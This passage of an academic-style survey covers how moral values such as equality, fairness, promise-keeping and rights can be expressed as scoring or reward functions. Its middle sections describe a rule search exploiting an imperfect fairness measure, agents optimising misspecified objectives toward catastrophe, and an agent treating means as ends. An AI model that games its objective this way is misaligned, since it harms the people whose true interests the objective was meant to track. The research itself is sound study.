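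With several values, the difference can also vary from one value to the next. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Bi-capacities Part I*, point out that the simplest approach gives each value the same weight on both sides of 0. A more flexible approach, which they trace to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, uses separate weights for positive and negative scores. Suppose equality has a weight of 0.7 when its score is positive and 0.4 when it is negative, and fairness has 0.3 and 0.6. A state with +1 for equality and −1 for fairness then scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. In the normalised version of this model, the weights on each side add up to 1, so a state with −1 for both values is exactly as bad as a state with +1 for both is good, and the model can't express the view that bad things matter more overall.

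Many philosophers hold that view about suffering. Karl Popper rejected the idea that pain is simply negative pleasure. Jamie Mayerfeld argues that many people would object to making one person suffer so that another could enjoy a slightly greater amount of pleasure. Some versions of the view give suffering more weight than happiness, and in the strongest versions no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering.

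One reply is that a well-chosen curve already gives suffering all the weight it deserves. Suppose a person would accept an hour of agony only in return for ten hours of joy. A designer who scores the agony at −1 should then score each hour of joy at 0.1. If the designer also multiplies all negative scores by ten because suffering matters more, the hour of agony will require 100 hours of joy, ten times what the person would accept. Extra weight makes sense only if the scores measure something like intensity or duration, which doesn't include how much the experience matters.

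This reply works against the moderate versions. It also gives designers a reason to check the shape of their curves, since Osman and d'Inverno's formula for an even workload is four times as steep on the good side as on the bad side. But the reply is weaker when the suffering and the joy belong to different people, because a person who would accept a trade for their own sake may not be entitled to impose it on someone else. And no curve with finite scores can express the strongest version, because enough small amounts of happiness will always outweigh any finite loss.

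### Why a floor can't express a prohibition

A program that maximises its average score may risk a state even if that state has the lowest possible score, −1. Suppose one option scores 0.3 for certain, and another has a 10% chance of −1 and a 90% chance of 0.5. The second option averages −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35, so the program will choose it. With these scores, it would accept any risk of the worst state below about 13%.

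The designer could make the program more cautious by scoring all acceptable states within a narrow range near the top. If they all score between 0.9 and 1, the program will never give up a certain acceptable state for a gamble with more than a 5% chance of −1. But for the program to refuse even a one-in-a-million chance of −1, the range would have to be only two millionths wide. The differences between acceptable states would then have almost no effect on the program's choices, except when the risks are equal.

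A floor also gives every state at or beyond it the same score. This can be dangerous when the designer has set the floor by capping how much harm counts. Suppose no deaths score 0 and ten or more score −1. A choice that certainly kills ten people scores −1, while one that has a 90% chance of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills nobody scores −0.9. The program will choose the second, although it kills 9,000 people on average. Raising the cap to 10,000 deaths fixes this example, but ten deaths then score only −0.001 on a linear scale.

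### Constraints, thresholds and strict priority

Other rules can treat the worst state differently from an ordinary loss. The table shows how five rules choose among three options. Option A always scores 0.3. Options B and C score 0.5, except for a 10% chance of −1 under B and a 0.1% chance of −1 under C.

| Rule | Options it permits | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise the average score | A, B and C | C |
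| Require an average of at least 0.3, then maximise it | A, B and C | C |
| Allow at most a 1% chance of −1, then maximise the average | A and C | C |
| Allow no chance of −1 | A | A |
| Minimise the chance of −1, then maximise the average | A, B and C | A |

A threshold on the average score doesn't help here, because good outcomes can raise the average and hide a serious risk. Montes and Sierra use such a threshold when they call values compatible to degree d if the average score for each is at least d. A threshold of 0 would rule out their best rules for equality, which average −0.28 for fairness, and also the baseline, where there is no tax to evade.

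A limit on the chance of −1 rules out option B, but the designer has to choose the limit, and even a low one lets risk accumulate over many decisions. A program that takes a 1% risk in each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of reaching the worst state at least once. The designer could apply the limit to all the decisions together, but would then need to know how many there will be.

A hard constraint removes the forbidden option. Montes and Sierra call a norm regimented if it makes the forbidden behaviour impossible, which they say is often feasible in virtual environments. An online auction, for example, can reject bids above a user's balance. In their tax society, by contrast, they limit the chance of catching an evader to one half, to reflect the difficulties of real tax authorities. Outside virtual environments, almost every action carries a tiny risk of a violation, so a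 constraint that allows no risk may rule out every option. A hard constraint also doesn't help to choose between options when all of them violate it. Rights are difficult to express as constraints on states, because they usually limit what someone may do and not only what may result.

Strict priority avoids that deadlock. It ranks one value first and uses the others only to break ties, so it still recommends the smallest violation when every option involves one. In the tax society, a single bounded function can even express strict priority for fairness over equality. With ten evaders, the possible fairness scores are 0.2 apart, and two equality scores can differ by at most 2. The function

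F = (11 × fairness + equality)/12

therefore always ranks the state with the higher fairness score first, because one step in fairness adds 2.2 to the bracket.

This works only for comparisons between single states. When the designer averages over many runs, the gap in fairness can be smaller than 0.2. If one set of rules averages 0.1 more for fairness and 1.2 less for equality, F ranks it lower, since 11 × 0.1 is 1.1, which is less than 1.2.

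If both scores can take any value in their ranges, no single number can express strict priority even for states. For each fairness score, the number for the state with the most equality would have to be higher than the number for the state with the least. Each fairness score would therefore need its own interval on the number line, with no overlap between intervals. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more possible fairness scores than fractions, so this is impossible. Strict priority also violates the Archimedean property, which is a condition of a standard theorem that Grabisch and colleagues cite for representing preferences by a sum of scores. Roughly, the property means that enough small gains in one respect can make up for any loss in another. The designer has to keep the two scores separate and compare them in order of priority.

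The main drawback of strict priority is that tiny differences in the first value override everything else. Montes and Sierra estimate each average from 500 simulated runs, which contain 5,000 evader outcomes. A difference of 0.002 in average fairness means five more of these evaders ended up in the poorest fifth. This could easily be chance, yet it would outweigh any gain in equality.

The designer could treat small differences in fairness as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences of up to 0.05 count as ties, and three sets of rules score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 for fairness and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for equality. The second beats the first on equality, the third beats the second on equality, and the first beats the third on fairness.

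## Using state scores to judge rules

A scoring function grades states, but a designer usually wants to grade rules. The usual method is to simulate the system many times under the rules, score what happens and take an average. Two published formulas do this, and they average different things.

Sierra and colleagues average over transitions. They use their pairwise preference, written Prf(s, s′), which is positive when s′ is better than s. To find the alignment of a norm, they add up the preferences for every transition on every path that is possible under the norm, and divide by the number of transitions:

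alignment = Σ Prf(s, s′) / (number of transitions)

Listing every path is rarely practical, so the method uses a random sample of paths of a fixed length. A positive result means the norm tends to move the system towards better states.

Montes and Sierra look only at where each path ends:

alignment = E[f(final state)]

Here f is the scoring function and E is the expected value over the paths that the norms allow. Averaging the final scores of many simulated runs gives an estimate of this expected value.

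The formulas also treat probability differently. Sierra and colleagues give every path the same weight, for simplicity. If a norm allows two equally long paths, and one leads to disaster but occurs only once in a million runs, their average gives the disastrous path a weight of one half, while an expected value gives it a weight of one in a million.

### When only the endpoints count

The two formulas often rank rules in the same order. Suppose the preference is a difference between scores, so that Prf(s, s′) = f(s′) − f(s). One of the preferences that Sierra and colleagues use for equality has this form, since it subtracts the inequality after a transition from the inequality before it. Along a path from s₀ to sₙ, the preferences add up to

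(f(s₁) − f(s₀)) + (f(s₂) − f(s₁)) + … + (f(sₙ) − f(sₙ₋₁)) = f(sₙ) − f(s₀)

The score of every state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If all rules start from the same initial states and all paths are equally likely and have the same length, the rules with the highest average preference are also those with the highest expected final score.

The numbers mean different things, though. The sum of the preferences along a path equals the preference for moving straight from the first state to the last, so if no single preference can exceed 1, the sum can't either. The average over ten steps is then at most 0.1. Rules that lower the Gini index from 0.33 to 0.025 in ten steps remove nearly all inequality, but their average preference is only about 0.03.

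An average of changes also can't distinguish a system that stays good from one that stays bad. *Measuring Value Alignment* gives the example of a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. The norm "always drive slow" keeps the car safe, so nothing changes along the path and the alignment with safety is 0. (This ignores the paper's own transition table, in which driving slowly has only a 0.9 chance of keeping the car safe.) The norm "drive fast when safe" gets about −0.22, which is correctly lower. But a norm that kept a crashed car in the accident state would also get 0.

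The same paper averages the preferences within each path before averaging over paths, whereas Sierra and colleagues pool all the transitions. The two methods can give different results when paths vary in length. If one path has a single transition with a preference of +0.5 and another has nine transitions with a preference of −0.1 each, pooling gives −0.04 and averaging path by path gives +0.2.

The cancellation depends on the preference being a difference of scores. For the preference described earlier that gives a move +0.24 and its reversal −0.6, going there and back adds up to −0.36, although the system ends where it began. The cancellation also depends on giving every transition the same weight. Sierra and colleagues suggest that someone might want states in the distant future to count for more, but doing this by weighting the changes has an odd effect. If the second of two changes counts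 double, the total is

(f(s₁) − f(s₀)) + 2(f(s₂) − f(s₁)) = 2f(s₂) − f(s₁) − f(s₀)

so a better middle state lowers the total. A society that goes from 0.3 to 0.8 to 0.9 gets 0.7, while one that falls from 0.3 to −0.5 before reaching 0.9 gets 2.0. A designer who cares more about later states should put the weights on the scores of the states.

### Scoring the whole path

Montes and Sierra mention that a designer could instead score every state on the path and take the average or the minimum. This can reverse a verdict. Suppose equality starts at 0.3 under two sets of rules. Under rules A, it drops to −0.8 for two steps and then rises to 0.9. Under rules B, it rises to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.8. Rules A score higher on the final state, but rules B have the higher average and minimum.

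| Method | Rules A | Rules B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the final state | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the changes | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average score after the start | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Lowest score after the start | −0.8 | 0.5 |

Someone who has to live through the two bad steps would probably choose B. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, an earlier version of the tax study, Montes and Sierra (2021) acknowledge that scoring the final state ignores how the system got there. They defend this by arguing that values and norms are worth as much as the tangible outcomes they produce. But people also experience the states along the way, so a consequentialist has no obvious reason to ignore those states.

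Scoring only the final state also makes the result depend on when the simulation stops. If some rules make a society's score alternate between 0.9 and −0.5, stopping after eleven steps instead of ten can reverse the verdict. Averaging the scores of all the states visited largely avoids this.

### Searching for the best tax rules

Montes and Sierra use their formula to search for good rules in the simulated tax society of 200 agents, ten of them evaders. Four norms determine what happens to its five wealth groups at each step:

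- Collection sets a tax rate for each group, as a share of its members' wealth.
- Redistribution sets the share of the common fund that goes to each group, whose members divide it equally.
- Detection sets the chance of catching an evader, which can't exceed one half.
- Fines set how much a detected evader pays on top of the tax, up to everything the evader owns.

Evaders receive their share of the fund like everyone else. The same ten agents always try to evade, however high the fine is. The results therefore show how the rules move money around, but not how people would respond to them.

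Twelve numbers describe a complete set of rules. Montes and Sierra search for the best numbers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far. It starts with 100 random sets of rules. To pick a parent, it draws two sets and keeps the one with the higher alignment. It then blends the numbers of two parents to make new sets, and carries the five best sets of each generation into the next. Each estimate of alignment takes 500 paths of ten steps, so evaluating 100 candidates takes half a million steps.

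They ran one search for each value, then scored the winning rules on the other value too. The rates below are listed from the poorest group to the richest.

| | Best rules for equality | Best rules for fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax rates | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% |
| Shares of the fund | 20%, 22%, 19%, 26%, 13% | 2%, 23%, 42%, 24%, 9% |
| Chance of detection | 44% | 45% |
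| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment with equality | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Alignment with fairness | −0.28 | 0.93 |

An equality score of 0.95 corresponds to a Gini index of about 0.025. A fairness score of 0.93 means that, on average, 96.5% of the evaders end up in the poorest fifth.

The search stops once it finds an alignment above 0.9, so a longer search might have found better rules than these, or very different ones. By a rough calculation, a policy that takes everything from everyone at every step, shares it out equally and catches half of the evaders would score about 0.91 for equality. The search could have stopped there too, and the equality score would not have reflected any problem with total confiscation.

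The rules for fairness have a detection rate and fine close to those in the rules for equality, so they rely less on punishment than one might expect. Montes and Sierra explain that evaders who escape detection rise into the richer groups, where taxes are high, and that most of the money then goes to the middle groups, which are mostly honest agents. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it has little chance of getting out.

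### Dividing the credit among the norms

Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value to measure how much each of the four norms contributes to alignment. In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides a coalition's earnings among its members. Here, the norms are the members and alignment takes the place of earnings.

Montes and Sierra represent the absence of a norm by replacing its numbers with those of the baseline: no tax, no detection, no fines, and an equal fifth of the fund for each group. Starting from the baseline, they add the norms one at a time and record how much each addition changes the alignment. A norm's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all 24 orders in which the four norms can be added.

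| Norm | Credit in the rules for equality | Credit in the rules for fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Total | 0.61 | 1.52 |

The totals equal the rise from the baseline because the changes in each order add up to it.

For equality, collection gets nearly all the credit. This suggests that the 61% fine in those rules means very little, because a norm that contributes only 0.01 could probably have ended up with a very different value. Montes and Sierra also think the credits support their idea that the gap between rich and poor shrinks as soon as taxes are collected. That is harder to accept, because a tax that takes the same share of everyone's wealth doesn't change the Gini index, and the rates in these rules are fairly similar.

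Suppose the members of the five groups hold 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 units each, which gives an index of 0.32. Collecting the taxes lowers it only to about 0.315, and returning the money in equal shares then lowers it to 0.22. Redistribution has a value of only 0.03 because the baseline already returns equal shares of whatever is collected, and the optimised shares differ little from those. The value therefore measures the benefit of departing from equal shares, not of giving the money back.

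Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm sometimes lowers alignment with fairness. They don't say which additions do this, but collecting taxes without detecting evaders is a likely case. Evaders would pay nothing and still receive money from the fund, so fewer of them would be in the poorest fifth than at the start.

### Side effects of the optimised rules

In the sample run under the rules for equality, most evaders became the richest agents even though inequality was low. This was possible because evaders make up only 5% of the population. If all 190 honest agents held the same amount, each evader could hold 54% more and the Gini index would still be only 0.025. The evaders did well despite being caught often. With a 44% chance of detection at each step, an evader has only a 0.3% chance of escaping ten times in a row.

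The rules for fairness harmed law-abiding agents, and the fairness score does not reflect this harm. Montes and Sierra report that these rules impoverished many law-abiding agents, most of whom ended up in the lower half of the wealth range. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are law-abiding. Together, the 40 members receive 2% of the fund, while the same number of agents in the middle group receive 42%.

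The equality score measures only equality, and still does so correctly. The fairness score is more doubtful, because many people would say that trapping honest agents in poverty is itself unfair. If it is, the score is an imperfect indicator of fairness, and the search exploited that imperfection.

### Optimising an incomplete measure

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an early model of this problem. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective must be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could still take resources from it to improve the attributes in the objective.

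Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The system's objective, however, includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement can first bring all four to 5, for a total of 20. Further optimisation takes revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and the other two to 0, and the total falls to 14.1. The objective improves throughout, so a designer who watches only that number won't know when to stop.

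Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, roughly, the loss has no limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while overall utility stays above a given level. If the true score can't fall below −1, the loss is limited, but the score can still reach −1. They show that letting the person revise the objective as the world changes can help. In the tax society, this would mean looking at the outcome of the first search, changing the fairness formula and searching again.

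### How many errors are too many?

An objective can also be dangerous when it leaves nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study an agent whose scoring function g has passed a test of similarity to the true function f. The agent changes the probabilities of the states of the world. With no optimising power, it leaves them as they were, and as its power grows without limit, it moves nearly all the probability to states where g is close to its maximum. They call g catastrophic if this drives the expected value of f to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation.

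Their simplest test limits the share of states on which the true scoring function f and the agent's function g disagree. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and therefore four states. The true scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent's function matches these scores except that it gives the crash a score of 1. One way to model optimisation is to multiply the probability of each state by exp(k × g), where k is the agent's power, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If all four states start out equally likely, the expected true score is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10, and below 0.01 at k = 50.

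One wrongly scored state is enough in this example, and Cross and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite world in which the true scores vary and no state has the top true score of 1. If some states do have a true score of 1, a catastrophic function has to score every one of them wrongly, since otherwise the agent might choose one of them. The test can therefore tolerate more errors when more states have a true score of 1.

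With a continuous range of states, no test of this kind is strict enough. Suppose a test accepts g if it differs from f by more than a small tolerance in only a tiny share of randomly drawn states. Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic g can always pass. They add a spike that makes g highest at a state where f is lowest. The spike can be so thin that random draws almost never land on it, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will still find it.

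They also consider an agent that cares about all the right attributes but trades them off differently. A restaurant manager might want to serve many meals and keep customers satisfied. Suppose the true score is twice the level of meals plus the level of satisfaction, but the agent doubles satisfaction instead. If the possible outcomes for meals and satisfaction are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the agent chooses the last, which has the lowest true score. If the middle outcome is (7, 7) instead, the agent chooses it, and it also has the highest true score. The damage therefore depends on which outcomes are possible and on the size of the error in the weights.

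These theorems show that catastrophic functions can pass the tests, not that they are likely to. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the most natural functions to be well aligned when the test is strict. Estimating the risk would require knowing which functions the training process tends to produce.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger claim. Its true function scores outcomes from −1 to +1, as in the tax society. The paper gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true function. In the situations it considers, an agent that acts at random is fairly harmless, but one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal does great damage. This is plausible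 for a superintelligent system that can rearrange the world, but much less so for a search over twelve tax settings that can only move money between 200 agents.

### When a small error stays small

Suppose g never differs from f by more than e in any state. Then the expected scores of any set of rules under f and g also differ by at most e. If a search picks the rules that score best under g, their true expected score is at most e below their score under g. The truly best rules score no higher under g, and their true score is at most e above their score under g. The chosen rules' true score is therefore at most 2e below that of the truly best rules, however powerful the search is. If the error is at most 0.05 in every state, the loss is at most 0.1.

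This doesn't contradict Cross and colleagues, because their tests allow large errors in a small share of states. A function that is wrong by 0.05 everywhere has a larger average error than one that is wrong by 2 in one state out of 1,000, yet the second can lead to a far worse choice.

Random variation in the tax simulations is an error of the harmless kind. With 500 paths, the typical error in the fairness score of the best rules is about 0.005, if outcomes for different evaders are independent. A search that compares many candidates will tend to favour those whose scores were raised by chance, but the rule it picks is unlikely to score more than a few hundredths below the best one.

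A loss that is small relative to the scoring scale can still be the largest the system allows. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0. To reach a valuable goal, it must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, and after reaching the goal it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal scores 1, the intermediate state scores −0.05, and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the ordinary state at each step. The best policy repeats this cycle and averages about 0.009 per step.

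Now suppose the designer scores the intermediate state at +0.05 because it leads to something good. The agent then scores best by staying there forever, with an apparent average of 0.05 but a true average of −0.05. The error was 0.1 and the loss is only about 0.06, well within the limit of 0.2. But the true averages that policies can achieve run only from −0.05 to 0.009, so the loss covers the entire range. A designer should judge the size of an error against the differences between the results that the rules can produce.

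This kind of error is easy to make when learning a function from human comparisons. Marklund and colleagues show that if people prefer a state partly because of what they expect to follow it, a standard learning method can include the expected benefits in the state's own score.

One response is to optimise less. Cross and colleagues recommend looking at designs such as quantilisers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from the best options instead of always taking the top one. If g overrates one option out of 1,000 and the quantiliser picks from the top 100, it has a 1% chance of choosing the overrated option. But it will usually miss the best option even when g is accurate.

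A designer can also test the function on the states that the search favours instead of on random ones. A random distribution of wealth will almost never put all ten evaders in the poorest fifth, so random tests would reveal little about states that score near +1 for fairness. Montes and Sierra's plots of the final distributions show such states, including how many honest agents are in the poorest fifth with the evaders.

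## Values that depend on history, rights or procedure

In each of two societies, four people start with 25 units of wealth each. In the first, two of them give some of their wealth to the other two, and the four end up with 10, 20, 30 and 40 units. In the second, two of them rob the other two, and the final holdings are the same as in the first. The equality score is 0.5 in both cases, as it should be. A score for respecting property ought to be lower in the second society. But if the state records only the four holdings, every function of the state gives both societies the same score.

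In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished end-state principles of justice, which judge a distribution by its structure alone, from historical principles, which also consider how people got what they have. His own historical theory entitles people to whatever they acquired fairly in the first place or received through voluntary transfers, and it requires redress for past injustice. In one example, a million basketball fans each willingly pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, making him far richer than anyone else. An end-state score that favours equality falls as the fans pay, but Nozick thinks the result is just if the starting point was. Someone could reject that conclusion because a fortune may give its owner power over people who never bought a ticket, and still accept that history matters to some extent.

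Other values also depend on the past. If Ann has 30 units and Ben has 20, we can't tell whether Ann has kept her word without knowing what she promised. An operation may leave a patient in the same physical condition whether or not the patient consented.

Fair procedure is a slightly different case. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients in equal need, one of whom is the director's friend. The director can toss a coin or give the kidney to the friend. If the outcome scores 0.4 whichever patient gets the kidney, the coin toss also has an expected score of 0.4, so averaging over outcomes can't make it better than favouritism.

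### Writing the history into the state

The usual fix is to add variables to the state. A designer can record how much of each holding came from theft, which promises are outstanding, whether a patient consented, and how the hospital chose between patients. The 2022 definition allows this because the designer decides what a state contains.

The number of states can grow quickly, though. Suppose an official gives one unit to either Ann or Ben every day. If the state is a full record of past recipients, a ten-day programme has 1,023 possible states in which the official must choose, and a thirty-day programme has more than a billion. If the state records only the day and how many units Ann has received, the numbers are 55 and 465. The shorter record is enough to check whether Ann and Ben received equal amounts, but not whether they took turns. The designer therefore needs to know in advance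 which parts of the past will matter. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) mentions the growth in the number of states as a reason to doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

Including everything that has happened in the state also weakens the claim that a value is a function of states. A designer can then take any list of permitted and forbidden histories and score the permitted ones +1 and the forbidden ones −1. This works as well for a rule against giving gifts on Tuesdays as for a rule against theft. The claim therefore rules out almost no verdicts, and all the moral content comes from the list.

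### Restating moral theories as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialise" a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which the same acts are right and wrong. *Structures of normative theories* (Dreier, 1993) describes a simple way to do this, which is to count the features of an act that are relevant under the theory among the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for instance, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

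The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a more general procedure, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. It takes the original theory's verdicts as input, so using it requires already knowing what the theory permits.

Philosophers disagree about what such a restatement achieves. Douglas Portmore thinks the agent's reasons for preferring one outcome to another determine whether an act is right or wrong, so he thinks the restated theory can be better than the original. Dreier thinks it is the same theory in a different notation, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperature. Seth Lazar restates his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can use decision theory to apply it when the facts are uncertain.

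Lazar's reason is the most relevant to scoring functions, since a program needs numbers to average over uncertain outcomes. Accepting it also doesn't require believing that outcomes are what ultimately matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that restatement works in the other direction too. A follower of Kant could restate utilitarianism by claiming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises happiness. The fact that a theory can be restated in consequentialist terms is therefore not evidence for consequentialism.

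### Limits on one's own actions

Restating a theory as a score over states is harder when the theory forbids an act even if it would prevent others from doing the same thing. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise. But if an impartial score falls by 1/3 for each broken promise, it favours breaking his promise, because the state in which he keeps it scores −2/3 and the state in which he breaks it scores −1/3.

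One solution is to give each person a different function. Suppose Abe's function counts his own broken promise three times as heavily as anyone else's:

f = −(3 × own broken promises + others' broken promises)/5

Keeping his promise now scores −0.4 and breaking it scores −0.6. Bert's function, which gives extra weight to Bert's promise, scores the same two states at −0.8 and −0.2. This method can also represent a parent's special duties to their children, but it requires the agent as an input, which the 2022 definition leaves out.

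Dreier thinks whether a theory gives everyone the same aims matters more than whether it is consequentialist. Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, notes that giving each person a separate ranking loses the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that limits on one's own actions are consistent with a value that is the same for everyone. His approach makes the outcomes themselves relative to the agent. A single function might then be enough, but it would have to score descriptions such as "I break my promise" instead of "Abe breaks his promise". Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, goes further and denies that duty-based theories need to give people different aims.

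Absolute limits are even harder to formalise, because a scoring function with a minimum of −1 can't express a prohibition. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a ban on lying restated so that each person assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies, which a bounded function can't represent.

### Brown's three obstacles

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories can't be restated as consequentialist ones. He represents a theory by the options it permits for each agent and each finite set of possible worlds, where a world includes everything that happens. A theory counts as consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds has the permitted options at the top in every choice. Brown proves that this is equivalent to meeting three conditions, and gives examples of theories that violate each of them.

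*Agent neutrality* requires that any two agents who face the same options have the same permissions. A theory that tells each of us not to violate rights breaks this requirement when we both face a choice between a world where only you violate a right and one where only I do. It permits me only the first and you only the second. Brown considers giving each person a separate ranking, but objects that there would then be no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise.

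The *no moral dilemmas* condition requires that at least one option always be permitted. A theory that forbids every violation of rights breaks this condition when every available option violates a right. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has a top, so it always permits something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier accepts this but replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible.

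Dominance requires that if one option is permitted and another is forbidden in the same choice, the second is forbidden whenever the first is available. Brown's counterexample is a theory that permits any option with at least 80% of the wellbeing of the best one. When the options have 120, 100 and 80 units of wellbeing, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permitted and 80 is forbidden. When the options have 100, 80 and 60 units, the threshold is 80, so both 100 and 80 are permitted. A single ranking cannot represent this theory, because it would have to place 100 above 80 in the first case and level with it in the second.

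These results show that Brown's definition of consequentialism does exclude some theories, but a designer can get around all three. The designer can handle the first case by using separate functions or by recording in the state who is choosing. The last disappears if the state also records which options were available, because choosing 80 when 120 was possible then leads to a different state from choosing 80 when 120 wasn't. Brown rules this out by assuming that any agent can face any set of worlds. He admits that if we considered only realistic choices, two agents might never face the same worlds, and agent neutrality would then exclude nothing.

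For dilemmas, a program needs to reject every option that scores below 0, instead of picking the one with the highest score, so that it can reject all the options.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of the same problem. Abel and colleagues study reward functions that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. They ask whether, for a given set of acceptable policies, such a reward function can make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

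Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states. This resembles "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Fairness can have the same structure. For example, an official gives one unit to Ann or Ben on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the state records only the day. The acceptable policies are the two in which each person gets one unit.

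Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for choosing Ann and Ben on Monday, and a₂ and b₂ the rewards on Tuesday. The acceptable policies earn a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂, while the unacceptable ones earn a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂. But

(a₁ + b₂) + (b₁ + a₂) = (a₁ + a₂) + (b₁ + b₂)

so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. In particular, if both acceptable policies are optimal, giving everything to Ann or everything to Ben is optimal too. Discounting Tuesday's reward doesn't help, because it only changes the sizes of a₂ and b₂.

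Recording Monday's recipient solves the problem, since the official can then earn a reward on Tuesday for choosing the other person. Recording Ann's and Ben's holdings also works, because if both start with nothing, the equality score of their final holdings is highest when each has received one unit. Holdings partly record who received what earlier, so a function of the final state can express some requirements that no fixed reward for each day's action can.

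Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which every acceptable policy must earn more than every unacceptable one, but acceptable policies can earn different amounts. The equation still rules out turn-taking. If the rule is instead that Ann must get at least one unit, a reward of 1 for choosing Ann and 0 for choosing Ben meets the weaker requirement, because the three acceptable policies earn 2, 1 and 1 and the unacceptable one earns 0. However, an official who maximises this reward will always give Ann both units.

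Some values concern what an agent would do in situations it never meets. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they earn the same total reward, so no choice of rewards can rank one above the other. A designer who wants an agent that would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one, can't express this through the rewards the agent earns.

Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is in small random systems, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this happened more often when the policies in a set differed more from each other. Random sets may not resemble the tasks that people care about, so the exact rates mean little. More usefully, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or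 reports that none exists. It also proves that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

### When a reward is enough

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for when a reward function can make all acceptable policies, and no others, optimal, including policies that choose at random. Each state must have a list of allowed actions such that the acceptable policies are exactly those that never take an action outside the list. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others then makes only the acceptable policies optimal. If no such lists exist, no reward function can do this.

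Under this condition, duties such as "never steal" and "never lie" are easy to express if the state shows which actions count as stealing or lying, because the program can check each step separately. Turn-taking is harder, because whether it is acceptable to choose Ann on Tuesday depends on Monday's choice. Rewards can therefore represent more than consequences, but a duty that links several choices is difficult to express when the state doesn't record the link.

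The condition also applies to the hospital's coin toss. If a policy that randomises between two patients is optimal, always choosing the friend is optimal too. The paper gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no reward of this kind can make the only optimal policy. A designer can avoid the problem by treating "hold a lottery" as an action with its own reward, provided the program can't rig the draw.

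*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) starts from the same exclusive-or example and considers rewards with several components. In the two-day programme, we could count Ann's and Ben's units separately and require each total to be at least 1. Only the two acceptable policies meet both requirements. Without adding anything to the state, separate scores with minimum levels can therefore express a task that no single total can.

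### Scoring actions instead of states

Another approach is to apply values directly to actions. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) defines a value by two functions, one that scores performing an action and one that scores omitting it, each from −1 to +1. The product of the two scores cannot be positive, so an action can't be praiseworthy both to perform and to omit.

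The example is a game in which agents walk between two points and may find garbage in their way. The two values are civility and timeliness.

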